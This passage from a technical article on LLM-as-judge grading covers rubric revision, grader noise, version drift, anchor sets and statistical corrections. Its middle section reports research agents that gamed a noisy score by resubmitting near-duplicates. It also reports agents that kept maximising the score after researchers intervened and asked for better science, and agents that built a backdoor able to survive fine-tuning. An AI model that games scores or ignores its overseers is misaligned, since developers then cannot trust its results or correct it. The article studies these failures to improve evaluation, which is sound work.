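Shao and colleagues also revise rubrics during training, but they remove criteria as well. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's answers to a question, together with the search results behind them. It then writes positive criteria that reward strengths or newly found facts the rubric had missed, and negative criteria that penalise bad habits, such as copying source passages word for word to make the citations look accurate.

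To keep the list short, a program deletes any of these added criteria on which all the answers score the same, and keeps a fixed number of those with the largest standard deviations. This suits GRPO, which learns only from score differences within a group of answers. But a large spread does not make a criterion important. If the grader guessed at random whether answers met a criterion, the scores would vary about as much as possible, and the program would tend to keep it. The program also deletes a penalty that has worked once no answer commits the fault, so GPT-4.1 must detect the fault if it returns.

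The added criteria raised the average score by at most 2 points, though the benefit grew as training continued. Reinforcement learning overall raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of the gain probably came from other parts of the training, including the initial rubrics written from search results. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward did not always mean better benchmark results.

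Shan and Shao warn that changing the rubric and the policy together can create feedback loops in which the criteria drift and the system depends increasingly on its evaluator. In both methods, a language model decides which differences deserve credit. If it tends to credit confident, heavily formatted answers, it can add that bias to the rubric, and the next policy will produce more of those answers for it to compare.

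### Scores from different versions

Scores from a revised rubric also can't be compared with earlier ones. Suppose an answer meets three of four equally weighted criteria and scores 0.75. Its score drops to 0.50 if the developer adds two criteria that it fails, or deletes two that it met. A training curve can therefore fall while the policy improves, or rise because someone removed a difficult criterion.

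Changing the rubric does not affect GRPO within a single step, as long as every answer to a question is graded with the same version. To measure progress across steps, a developer needs a fixed rubric that is not used in the reward, like the human-written test rubrics in Rezaei and colleagues' experiment. That rubric will have gaps too. If it mostly rewards the presence of facts, scores may rise steadily while the answers become longer and less accurate, so it should include criteria for the faults that the developer has found during training. Each time the developer adds a criterion, they need to regrade all the saved answers before comparing old scores with new ones.

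## Does the grader give the same work the same score?

Comparisons between saved answers depend on a consistent grader. A language model may give the same answer different scores a minute apart, and after a few months its provider may have replaced it with a new version. Random variation lets an optimisation loop keep answers that scored well by chance, and a new version can make old and new scores incomparable.

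### Keeping the luckiest score

Suppose a report deserves 70 points out of 100, and the grader's scores for it vary around 70 with a standard deviation of 3. If an agent submits the identical report $n$ times and keeps the best score, its expected gain is

$$G = \sigma\, m_n$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The last column of the table shows the gain if every submission gets the average of nine separate gradings, which cuts the standard deviation from 3 to 1.

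| Submissions | $m_n$ | Gain, one grading each | Gain, average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.7 | 3.2 |

Most of the gain comes early. An agent can gain 4.6 points just by submitting ten copies of the same report, while a real improvement of that size could take it hours.

Real graders can be at least this noisy. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, repeated grades from the same model for the same essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points. If that noise is roughly normal, the highest of 100 grades for one essay would be about 109 points above its average grade. Essays on the same topic differed by a standard deviation of about 117 points, so resubmitting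 an essay 100 times and keeping the highest grade could raise its score almost as much as improving the essay by one standard deviation.

Much of this noise comes from the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Sunkavalli used 0.7, and setting it to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variance, depending on the model. But even if a grader always gives identical text the same score, moving a comma may change that score, which would let an agent get a different score by making a trivial edit.

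### What research agents did with a noisy score

Agents exploited noise in two of Arcadia Impact's three case studies from 2026. In one, they had to teach a model bundles of made-up concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could infer a bundle's missing members from the others. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well.

The team also used "check-ins". It copied an agent's conversation partway through the run and asked the copy what it was working on. Another model then rated, from 0 to 100, how well the agent's goal and behaviour matched the researcher's intent. Low ratings led the team to an agent that had decided the held-out score was mostly noise and had submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row. Another agent had ignored the public test and worked directly against the held-out score. The researcher had not noticed these lapses,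 though they did not spoil the run.

The blog-post run, in which the agents resubmitted the same text hoping for a lucky score, went much worse. The post was meant to present evidence that AI safety researchers pick up opinions from Claude, but after about 150 submissions it had barely changed. The researchers intervened and asked for better science, but the agents kept following their original instruction to maximise the score. A second run, with a different model and no intervention, ended similarly. At one point an agent restarted with an empty context and began to collect new data, but it went back to chasing the score when it lost first place on the leaderboard.

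In the remaining case study, the agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, and make it survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost at once, then built harder tests and found a method that made the backdoor survive random fine-tuning. The team called this by far its most successful run, and a repeat with one agent fewer produced similar behaviour. The team's explanation is that the agents could no longer raise their score, so they pursued the task's intended goal instead.

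The tasks also differed in ways that explanation leaves out. An agent can measure whether a backdoor survives training, so it can build a useful test without help, whereas nobody had a good test for the blog post. The team also acknowledges that telling the agents which conclusion to argue for may have encouraged them to game the score. The case studies therefore don't show that research generally improves when a metric stops working.

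### Averaging, regrading and submission limits

Averaging several gradings of each idea reduces the effect of luck on the scores and helps a loop choose better ideas. Suppose 100 ideas vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the grader's noise has a standard deviation of 3. If the ideas are graded once each, the top scorer appears about 7.9 points better than average, but only about 0.8 points of that lead are real. If each idea's score is the average of nine gradings, the winner's real lead rises to about 1.8 points. A grader without noise would find an idea about 2.5 points better than average.

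Grading 100 ideas nine times each takes 900 calls. The developer can reduce this to 190 by grading every idea once, regrading the best ten nine times each, and choosing among those ten by the new scores alone. The ten were selected for their high first scores, so those scores are probably too high and the developer has to discard them.

Regrading only the winner takes even less grading. It gives an unbiased estimate of how good the winner is, which makes it a useful check on whether a loop has profited from noise, but it can't recover a better idea that had an unlucky first score. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, regraded research proposals after six rounds of revision against a grader and found no detectable inflation. Their loop had only six rounds and no memory between calls, so it had far less opportunity to exploit luck than agents with hundreds of submissions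 and a leaderboard.

Cutting the submission limit from 200 to 20 only reduces the gain from pure resubmission from 8.2 points to 5.6 in the example above, and it also stops agents from testing 180 ideas that might have been good. The scoring program can instead store each submission's score and return it whenever the same text arrives again. This removes the gain from exact copies with no downside, but near-duplicates still need averaging or a reviewer, such as the one Anthropic used to screen methods in its second study.

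Averaging repeated gradings does not correct a grader that is consistently too harsh. Sunkavalli found that one or two gradings were enough to make each model's scores fairly repeatable, but on three of four sets of English essays, even the best model made larger errors than a second trained human did.

### Four reasons why scores change over time

Grader drift is a change over time in the standard a grader applies to the same work. When average scores rise or fall over several months, a developer has to distinguish drift from other possible causes.

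| What changed | Example | Does regrading old answers reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The grader model | The provider replaces one version with another | Yes |
| The rubric | Someone rewords a criterion | Yes |
| The outputs | The policy starts using a phrase that the grader overrates | Only if the old answers contain the phrase |
| Human standards | Reviewers come to accept vague warnings | Only if people regrade the old answers too |

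Testing an edited rubric on one benchmark can miss a loss of accuracy in other domains. *When Rubrics Backfire*, presented at ICLR 2026, reports that edits which preserved a grader's benchmark performance reduced its accuracy in another domain by up to 27.9%.

### Replacing the grader model

The clearest measurements of drift come from giving old and new versions of a model the same work. Sunkavalli made five such comparisons on the Brazilian essays. The last column gives the old and new versions' correlations with human scores.

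| Old grader | New grader | Change in average score (out of 1,000) | Correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

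A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would have seen its pupils' average score drop by 133 points without any change in their writing. The correlation never fell, so a developer who checked only that would have approved every change. Quadratic-weighted kappa, which does depend on the level of the scores, fell from 0.36 to 0.25 with the same switch.

The study used a single cloud platform, so changes in the platform's software could have caused part of each shift. Because the human scores came from essay-correction websites, it is uncertain which version was closer to the proper standard. Neither point matters much to a user, who would have received the lower scores either way.

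A developer can correct a shift in the average by having both versions grade the same essays and adding the difference. With 100 essays, this brought the false decline of 133 points to within about 13 points of zero in 95% of simulated cases. But the correction applies only to the kind of work used to measure it. On four sets of English school essays, Sonnet 4.6 gave higher scores than Sonnet 4.5, by an average of about 3% of the score range. Adding 13% of the range to those scores would have widened the gap between the two versions.

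A new version can also change how the answers rank. Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open-weight models on research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5, fairly evenly across weak and strong proposals. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, so adding a constant to its scores cannot correct for both shifts. Gemma 4 may well be the better grader, since it separated sound from flawed proposals by nearly four times as much as Gemma 3 did, but anyone who adopts it has to regrade the old proposals.

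Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its scores were almost useless for telling them apart. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and when asked only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed proposals than for the sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in its scores. The model did distinguish good code reviews from bad ones, so a developer who had tested it only on code reviews would have missed the failure.

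If a research pipeline funds the top 30% of proposals and 93% of all proposals are tied, the tie-breaking rule chooses at least three quarters of those funded. Zhang and Yang report that 59% of the top group changed between Mistral 3.1 and 3.2. The version change explains only part of this, because regrading with an unchanged model replaced about 45% of the group. Between Gemma versions, 39% of the top group changed, and the version change accounted for 35 of those 39 percentage points. A comparison between versions therefore needs a second grading by the same version as a baseline.

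The effect of these shifts depends on the loop. GRPO training is unaffected if the grader becomes uniformly harsher, but a change in how it ranks the answers changes what the policy learns. On a leaderboard, even a uniform shift is harmful because earlier entries keep their old scores. If the new grader is harsher, later ideas may never reach the top, even if they are better.

### People change their criteria as they grade

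The people who set the standard can change too. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this from tests of EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks. GPT-4 suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each, some as code and some as prompts for a grader. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool picks the checks that best match those marks.

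Nine industry practitioners with experience of language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. The standard task used GPT-3.5-Turbo to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. The model was instructed not to extract hashtags.

Grading the outputs changed what the participants wanted, an effect that Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants at first rejected any output that included an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most of the entities were proper nouns.

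The hashtag rule caused a similar problem. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant did not want the company extracted, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same code, which looked for the hash symbol and so matched only the second participant's grades. A third participant had not considered the question until it came up in an output, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

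Some of these changes improve a rubric. The participants found cases that the instructions had not covered, and the two who graded outputs before choosing criteria said this helped. Other changes may lower the standard. Moving from "all proper nouns" to "most" could reflect a better understanding of the task, or it could mean the participants had got used to the model's mistakes. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it had no independent measure of which standard was better. It was also small and short, and the criteria might have settled with more time, although Shankar and colleagues doubt it.

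One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. A developer can reduce this pressure by letting people revise their earlier grades when a criterion changes, and by recording the reason for the change. For the sodium bicarbonate question, physicians might decide after 50 answers that "monitor closely" is too vague to count as recommending a repeat blood test. They should then regrade the first 50 answers, or the set will be graded to two standards.

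### How examination boards detect drift

Testing organisations have long dealt with the same problem in human markers, and call it rater drift. In England, senior examiners choose real answers, called seeds, before marking begins. They agree on a definitive mark for each seed and on how far another examiner's mark may differ from it, according to *Exam marking* (2018), a blog post by Ofqual, the country's exam regulator. The exam board then places the seeds at random among the ordinary answers, according to the Cambridge Assessment article *Which is better*. At the Welsh board, examiners mark eight seeds for each question and cannot see the senior examiner's mark, according to WJEC's *Marking of examination scripts*.

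According to *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), examiners can continue if their marks stay within the tolerance. Otherwise they may get guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking. A later update acknowledges that some answers may deserve more than one legitimate mark, which a single definitive mark cannot capture. The tolerance only partly makes up for this.

Seeds detect examiners who depart from this year's standard. To check whether the standard has changed between years, the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has current scorers regrade answers from earlier tests. In 2020, for example, scorers regraded reading answers by nine-year-olds from 2012, according to the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) table *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*.

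With such monitoring, human drift can be small. Measurement Inc., a testing company, reports in its summary *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* that drift changed pupils' final results by less than one point on scales of 432 to 582 points. Those results combine many questions, and some essay traits drifted noticeably, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 133-point drop for Sonnet. Still, changing the model replaces every grader at once, which examination boards rarely do with their examiners.

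### A test with 200 regraded answers

The equivalent for a language-model grader is an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs with settled human grades. The grader regrades these outputs at intervals. Suppose a developer has 200 anchor answers and tracks one verdict on each, such as whether the answer recommends the right dose. After the provider updates the grader, the results are as follows.

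| | New verdict: met | New verdict: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Old verdict: met | 112 | 18 |
| Old verdict: not met | 6 | 64 |

The share of answers marked "met" has fallen from 65% to 59%. McNemar's test checks whether this could be chance, using only the 24 verdicts that changed. If the changes were random noise, each would be equally likely to go in either direction, so we would expect about 12 each way. The statistic is

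$$\chi^2 = \frac{(18-6)^2}{18+6} = \frac{144}{24} = 6.0$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.014. An exact calculation gives 0.023, so the evidence for a stricter grader is fairly strong by either method.

The developer needs the human grades to tell which version is right. If people marked 15 of the 18 newly rejected answers as "not met", the old grader had been giving false credit and the update mostly corrected it. If they marked most of them as "met", the new grader is too strict.

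McNemar's test also misses changes that cancel out. If 30 of 200 verdicts changed in each direction, the statistic would be 0 although 30% of the verdicts had changed. To detect this, the developer should compare the total number of changed verdicts with the number that change when the old version grades the anchors twice. With Hisada and colleagues' grader, about 15 of 200 verdicts would change between two runs of the same version.

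Two mistakes in building the set can produce false results. The test assumes the 200 verdicts are independent, but if they are eight verdicts on each of 25 answers, misreading one answer can change several verdicts at once. If the developer picks anchors because the old grader scored them highly, some of those high scores were luck, so the average will fall on regrading even if nothing has changed. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, study how such design choices affect the statistics used to detect drift in human scoring.

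The number of anchors should depend on the smallest change that would matter. In Sunkavalli's data, regrading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the two Opus versions took about 100 essays.

### Testing again and again

A developer who runs the test every week will eventually get a false alarm. With a 5% threshold, 20 independent tests produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports that a common monitoring method, which repeats a test after every new result without correcting for the repetition, raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

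Li uses a method that allows checking at any time. It resembles a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and repeatedly bets that the grader has become harsher:

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big[1 + \lambda_i\,(q_0 - g_i)\big]$$

Here $g_i$ is the difference between the grader's score and the human score on the $i$-th regraded anchor, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $q_0$ is its average at the start of monitoring, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, which the program fixes before the result is known. If the grader has not changed, the bets win nothing on average, and the chance that $W$ ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the developer checks it.

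Suppose $q_0$ is 0.50, every bet has size 1, and the grader's scores fall by a tenth of the scale. Because of the rescaling, $g$ falls by half as much, to 0.45, so each anchor multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05 and the alarm goes off after 62 anchors. Real differences vary from anchor to anchor, so detection usually takes longer. A second gambler bets that the grader has become more lenient, and the threshold rises with the number of bets run at once.

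The anchors also help explain why scores fall on new work. If scores fall on both the anchors and the new answers, the grader has probably become stricter. If they fall only on the new answers, the policy or product has probably got worse. Li tested this method by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one regrading for every five new items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one regrading for every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each. With a small anchor set, the grader may therefore appear stable when it has changed.

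### New outputs and moving standards

Regrading anchors can show that a grader has changed, but a grader that stays the same can still become less accurate as the work changes. GPT-4o-mini's standards presumably stayed the same during Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, yet a growing share of the new credit it gave was undeserved. If the researchers had regraded answers from the untrained policy at the end of the run, they would probably have found no drift. Those early answers contained fewer of the long, vague passages that the grader overrated.

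The anchor set therefore needs new material as the policy changes. A developer can have people grade a sample of recent outputs, chosen to reflect where errors are likely, and add them as a separate group. The original anchors should stay in use, because if recent outputs replaced them, a change in the average could come from the grader or from the new anchors, and nobody could tell which. NAEP similarly adds notes to its scoring materials that record how scorers applied the guide to new kinds of answers.

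Drift is harder to detect when reviewers and the grader keep adjusting to each other. Suppose reviewers see the grader's score before giving their own and move slightly toward it, and the developer retunes the grader each month to match the reviewers' latest scores. If both become one point more lenient each month, they will agree as closely after a year as they did at the start, so monthly agreement figures won't show that both now score the same work 12 points higher.

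NAEP shows how to avoid this problem by separating two kinds of agreement. Agreement between current scorers shows whether they apply the same standard, and agreement with scores from earlier years shows whether that standard has changed. A developer can do the same by mixing some of the original anchors into the reviewers' ordinary work, with the old human grade and the grader's verdict hidden. If reviewers now accept answers they rejected a year ago, the human standard has changed.

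Such a change may be justified, because medical guidelines change and an anchor that recommends last year's dose may now be wrong. Li accepts that frozen human grades can become outdated and recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time. When relabelling an anchor, the developer should keep the old grade next to the new one and note the reason. Otherwise a deliberate correction will later look the same as a gradual loss of rigour.

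### Changing versions without losing the comparison

Providers eventually withdraw old models. During Sunkavalli's study, the platform cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before it graded the English ones. An open-weight grader avoids this, since the developer can keep a copy. A developer who uses a hosted grader should save every answer and verdict, so that they can compare a new version with one that has been withdrawn.

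It is best to change the grader and the rubric at different times. If both have to change together, the developer can grade the same answers under all four combinations of old and new grader and rubric while the old grader is still available. The average scores below are invented.

| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 62 | 66 |
| New grader | 55 | 57 |

Overall, the score fell by 5 points, from 62 to 57. The new rubric raised scores by 4 points with the old grader but by only 2 with the new one, perhaps because the new grader applied one of the reworded criteria more strictly. A developer who compared only 62 with 57 might have blamed the new rubric for the fall, even though it raised scores with both graders.

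## How many human checks are needed, and of which outputs?

People can measure a grader's error rate to within several percentage points by checking a few hundred randomly chosen outputs. The precision depends on how many outputs they check, and hardly at all on how many the grader has scored. This makes human checking practical even though a training run can involve a million machine gradings and a physician might judge only 20 outputs an hour. A sample of this size may still miss a rare exploit, and the estimate goes out of date as the policy changes.

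### What a random sample can rule out

If the grader is wrong on a share $p$ of its verdicts, the chance that $n$ random checks find no error is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about $3/n$ after $n$ checks that find no error. The limit is 5% after 60 such checks and 1% after 300. If people find three errors in 60 checks, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 14%.

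The same arithmetic gives the chance that a random sample contains no example of an exploit:

| Share of outputs with the exploit | 50 checks | 150 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2% | 36% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 47% | 22% |

Exploits tend to spread quickly once a policy has found them, as most of Wang and colleagues' planted biases did, so the middle row is less worrying than it looks. If reviewers miss an exploit when it appears in 2% of outputs, it will often be so common by the next check that they are very unlikely to miss it again. Checking 50 outputs at each of ten checkpoints is therefore safer than checking 500 before training starts.

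These figures assume independent checks, so 60 verdicts on six answers give much less information than 60 verdicts on 60 answers. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced a false difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations, compared with 3.5% when each repository was treated as a unit.

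The sample should also suit the type of error the developer wants to find. False credit can occur only where the grader marked a criterion as met, so a developer worried about reward hacking should sample mainly from criteria marked as met.

### Looking where errors are likely

People find more errors per hour if they focus on the highest-scoring answers, which include those that gained most from the grader's mistakes. It also helps to check criteria on which the training grader and a stronger reference grader disagree, though this won't reveal errors that both graders make. Criteria whose pass rates have suddenly jumped are worth checking too, because a policy often improves faster when it has found a shortcut than when it is learning medicine.

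Errors from a targeted sample don't give the overall error rate unless the developer reweights them. Suppose the grader has scored 1,000 answers with one verdict each, and is wrong on 30% of the top-scoring tenth and 5% of the rest. People check 40 answers from each group and find 12 errors in the first and two in the second. The raw rate is 14 out of 80, or 17.5%. But each checked answer in the top group stands for 2.5 answers, and each in the other group for 22.5, so the estimated number of errors is

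$$12 \times 2.5 + 2 \times 22.5 = 75$$

out of 1,000, or 7.5%. The weight is one divided by the answer's chance of selection, which the developer therefore has to fix and record before drawing the sample.

Targeting makes this overall estimate slightly worse here, with a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points compared with 2.9 for 80 answers drawn at random from the whole pool. It is worth doing mainly to find exploits, because people see 40 of the top answers instead of about eight. To minimise the standard error, the developer would check each group at a rate proportional to the spread of its errors, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Here that means about 15 answers from the top group and 65 from the rest, which lowers the standard error to 2.7 points. Ameur and colleagues found a similarly small benefit, with a variance about 7% lower under the ideal allocation than under uniform sampling.

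Every output still needs some chance of being checked. If nobody checks low-scoring answers, no weighting can recover the errors among them. The chance should not be tiny, since an error found in an answer with a 1-in-200 chance counts as 200 errors and can dominate the estimate. Each topic also needs a minimum number of checks. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) reports that several graders looked well calibrated when all domains were pooled, although their calibration differed substantially between domains.

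### Sending uncertain verdicts to people

Some systems use the grader's inconsistency to choose which outputs people check. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, used Qwen 2.5-72B to grade pupils' short science answers, ten times each. The system kept a grade only if a large enough majority of the runs agreed, and otherwise sent the answer to a human. With two possible grades, correct or incorrect, raising the required majority from 55% to 95% cut the share graded by machine from 98.2% to 85.6% and raised accuracy on that share from 77.4% to 81.1%. With five possible grades, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.1%, but the machine then graded only 54% of the answers.

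The mechanism did pick out hard cases. By the two-grade figures, the grader was right on only about 52% of the extra answers that the stricter threshold deferred, little better than chance. But it was wrong on 19% of the answers it was confident about, so even if people graded every deferred answer perfectly, about 16 of every 100 answers would keep a wrong grade.

Deferral would probably work less well against a trained policy. A grader that always gives credit for a stock phrase returns the same verdict every time, so the answer is never sent to a human. Deferral also distorts the average if the developer drops the uncertain answers, because a policy that writes more borderline answers would have more of its work excluded. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) make this point about graders that abstain in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. The developer has to include the human grades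 in the average and also check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

### Correcting a machine score

Human checks can also correct the score itself. Two error rates matter. Sensitivity is the share of criteria that are truly met which the grader marks as met, and specificity is the share of truly unmet criteria which it marks as not met. The observed pass rate combines correct credit with false credit:

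$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the 1978 Rogan-Gladen correction as the classic way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test. If a grader passes 70% of the criteria, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, the estimated true rate is 0.50/0.75, or 67%.

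The size of the correction depends on the pass rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula to a grader that judged whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At those rates an observed 20% stays at 20%, but an observed 5% becomes about 2%, because more than half of the apparent matches would be false. When a grader misses most faults, the observed fault rate is instead too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines chatbots that handle transactions, estimates that its grader recognised about a fifth of the known fault patterns. It concludes that the true fault rate cannot be inferred from a reported rate near zero, and that a proper correction would require people to label about 200 items.

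The correction is only as precise as the human checks behind it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance as

$$\frac{1}{(s_1 + s_0 - 1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{s_0(1-s_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

where $s_1$ is the sensitivity, $s_0$ the specificity, $p$ the observed rate over $N$ machine verdicts and $\theta$ the corrected rate. People found $m_1$ of the checked criteria met and $m_0$ unmet. More machine verdicts shrink only the first term. In the 67% example, with 200 human checks, the 95% interval is about ±5.4 points even if the machine grades a million answers.

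Comparisons need more human checks. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer put one condition 11.3 points ahead of another, and the correction reduced this gap to 3.2 points. With 48 human-checked items per condition, the interval for the corrected gap ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, too wide to tell which condition was better.

### Why old checks mislead

Suppose the developer measured the two error rates before training. During training, the policy learned to write vague answers that the grader accepts, which lowered the grader's specificity from 0.80 to 0.60. The same observed 70% now corresponds to a true rate of 0.30/0.55, or 55%, but a developer who uses the old error rates still gets 67%.

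The error can make a policy appear to improve when it has not. If the true rate was 55% both before and after training, the grader would have passed 61% of the criteria before training, which the formula would have corrected to 55%. After training, the corrected score is 67%, so the developer would report a 12-point improvement, with a confidence interval.

Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays unbiased when the share of good answers changes, provided the grader's error rates stay fixed. This helps when the same kind of answer only becomes better or worse on average. Training against a grader changes those error rates, because it selects for answers the grader misjudges.

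Even without training, a grader's error rates can differ between the models it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3. On mathematics, it scored about the same on both. One biology comparison that assumed the same error rates for both models confidently picked the wrong one as better. Ameur and colleagues found similar failures in a partly simulated benchmark of four agents. Corrections that assumed shared error rates were off by up to 24.5 points and never recovered the right ranking in 250 repetitions, while fresh random checks of each agent kept the bias below 0.3 points.

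A small test can show whether old rates still hold. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calibrates a grader on a few human labels, then tests for each new policy whether the human grades still match the calibrated scores on average. In the running example, the old rates imply that about 10 of every 100 credited criteria did not deserve credit. With the lower specificity, that rises to 26, so 100 new human checks of credited criteria would usually reveal the change.

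### Prediction-powered inference

If people have to check each new policy anyway, a simpler correction avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average machine grade over a large set and add the average of the human grade minus the machine grade on a small random sample from the same population.

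For example, the grader passes 70% of 10,000 criteria. People check 200 of them at random and find that the grader was too generous on 36 and too strict on 5. The average difference is (5 − 36)/200, or −15.5 points, so the estimated pass rate is 54.5%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is, but a bad grader makes the confidence interval wider because the differences vary more.

A very bad grader can make it wider than human labels alone would. To prevent this, a later version, described in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), gives the grader an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

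$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,(h_j - \lambda g_j)$$

Here $g$ is a machine grade and $h$ a human one. The first sum covers the $N$ outputs that only the machine graded, and the second covers the $n$ outputs that people also graded. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, and setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves out the machine grades. With the best choice of $\lambda$, the estimate is never less precise than one based on human labels alone.

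The table gives each method's 95% interval, in percentage points, using 200 fresh, randomly sampled human labels and a practically unlimited number of machine grades.

| Method | Specificity 0.80, true rate 67% | Specificity 0.60, true rate 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.5 | ±6.9 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | ±5.4 | ±9.3 |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | ±4.4 | ±6.0 |
| Prediction-powered, best $\lambda$ | ±4.2 | ±5.5 |

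Once the grader has deteriorated, the older correction is worse than ignoring the grader. Prediction-powered inference still helps, though less than before, and is the better default for a developer with fresh labels.

### How many labels a grader can save

The saving has a ceiling. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method using a random sample of labels can stretch it by more than

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

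where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and machine verdicts. If $\rho^2$ is 0.5, then $\tau$ is 2, and 100 human labels with the grader's help are worth at most 200 without it. More machine grades can't raise this limit.

They then show that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 whenever the grader agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. For example, if a grader is right on 85% of verdicts and the model it judges gets 90% of its answers right, the grader saves at most half of the labels. Intuitively, most of the apparent failures may then be the grader's mistakes. In experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the saving with yes-or-no verdicts stayed below a factor of two, often far below, except where leading models judged a much weaker one. Earlier studies rarely increased the effective sample by more than 50%.

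Rubric grading can exceed this limit, because checking whether an answer mentions a repeat blood test is easier than writing a good answer. In the first column of the table above, the grader is right on 90% of verdicts and the policy meets 67% of the criteria, so the condition for the limit doesn't hold, and 200 labels are worth about 490. The gain depends heavily on the grader's quality. If 30% of the science criteria were truly met, the error rates that Mahmoud and colleagues measured before training imply a factor of about 3 for GPT-OSS-120B but only 1.4 for GPT-4o-mini. These estimates treat their reference panel as correct. As a policy improves and its answers get harder to fault, the limit of two may start to apply.

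Human labels are still needed even when agreement is high. Dorner and colleagues note that a grader with 90% agreement can be biased by up to 10 points in either direction, and the bias can differ between models. Without human labels, two checkpoints' machine scores would have to differ by more than 20 points to guarantee which checkpoint is better.

### Who should check, and what they should see

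All these methods treat the human grade as correct. Lee and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume people either agree or settle disagreements by a fixed procedure. But physicians often disagree, and when real errors are rare, the human graders' own mistakes can outnumber them.

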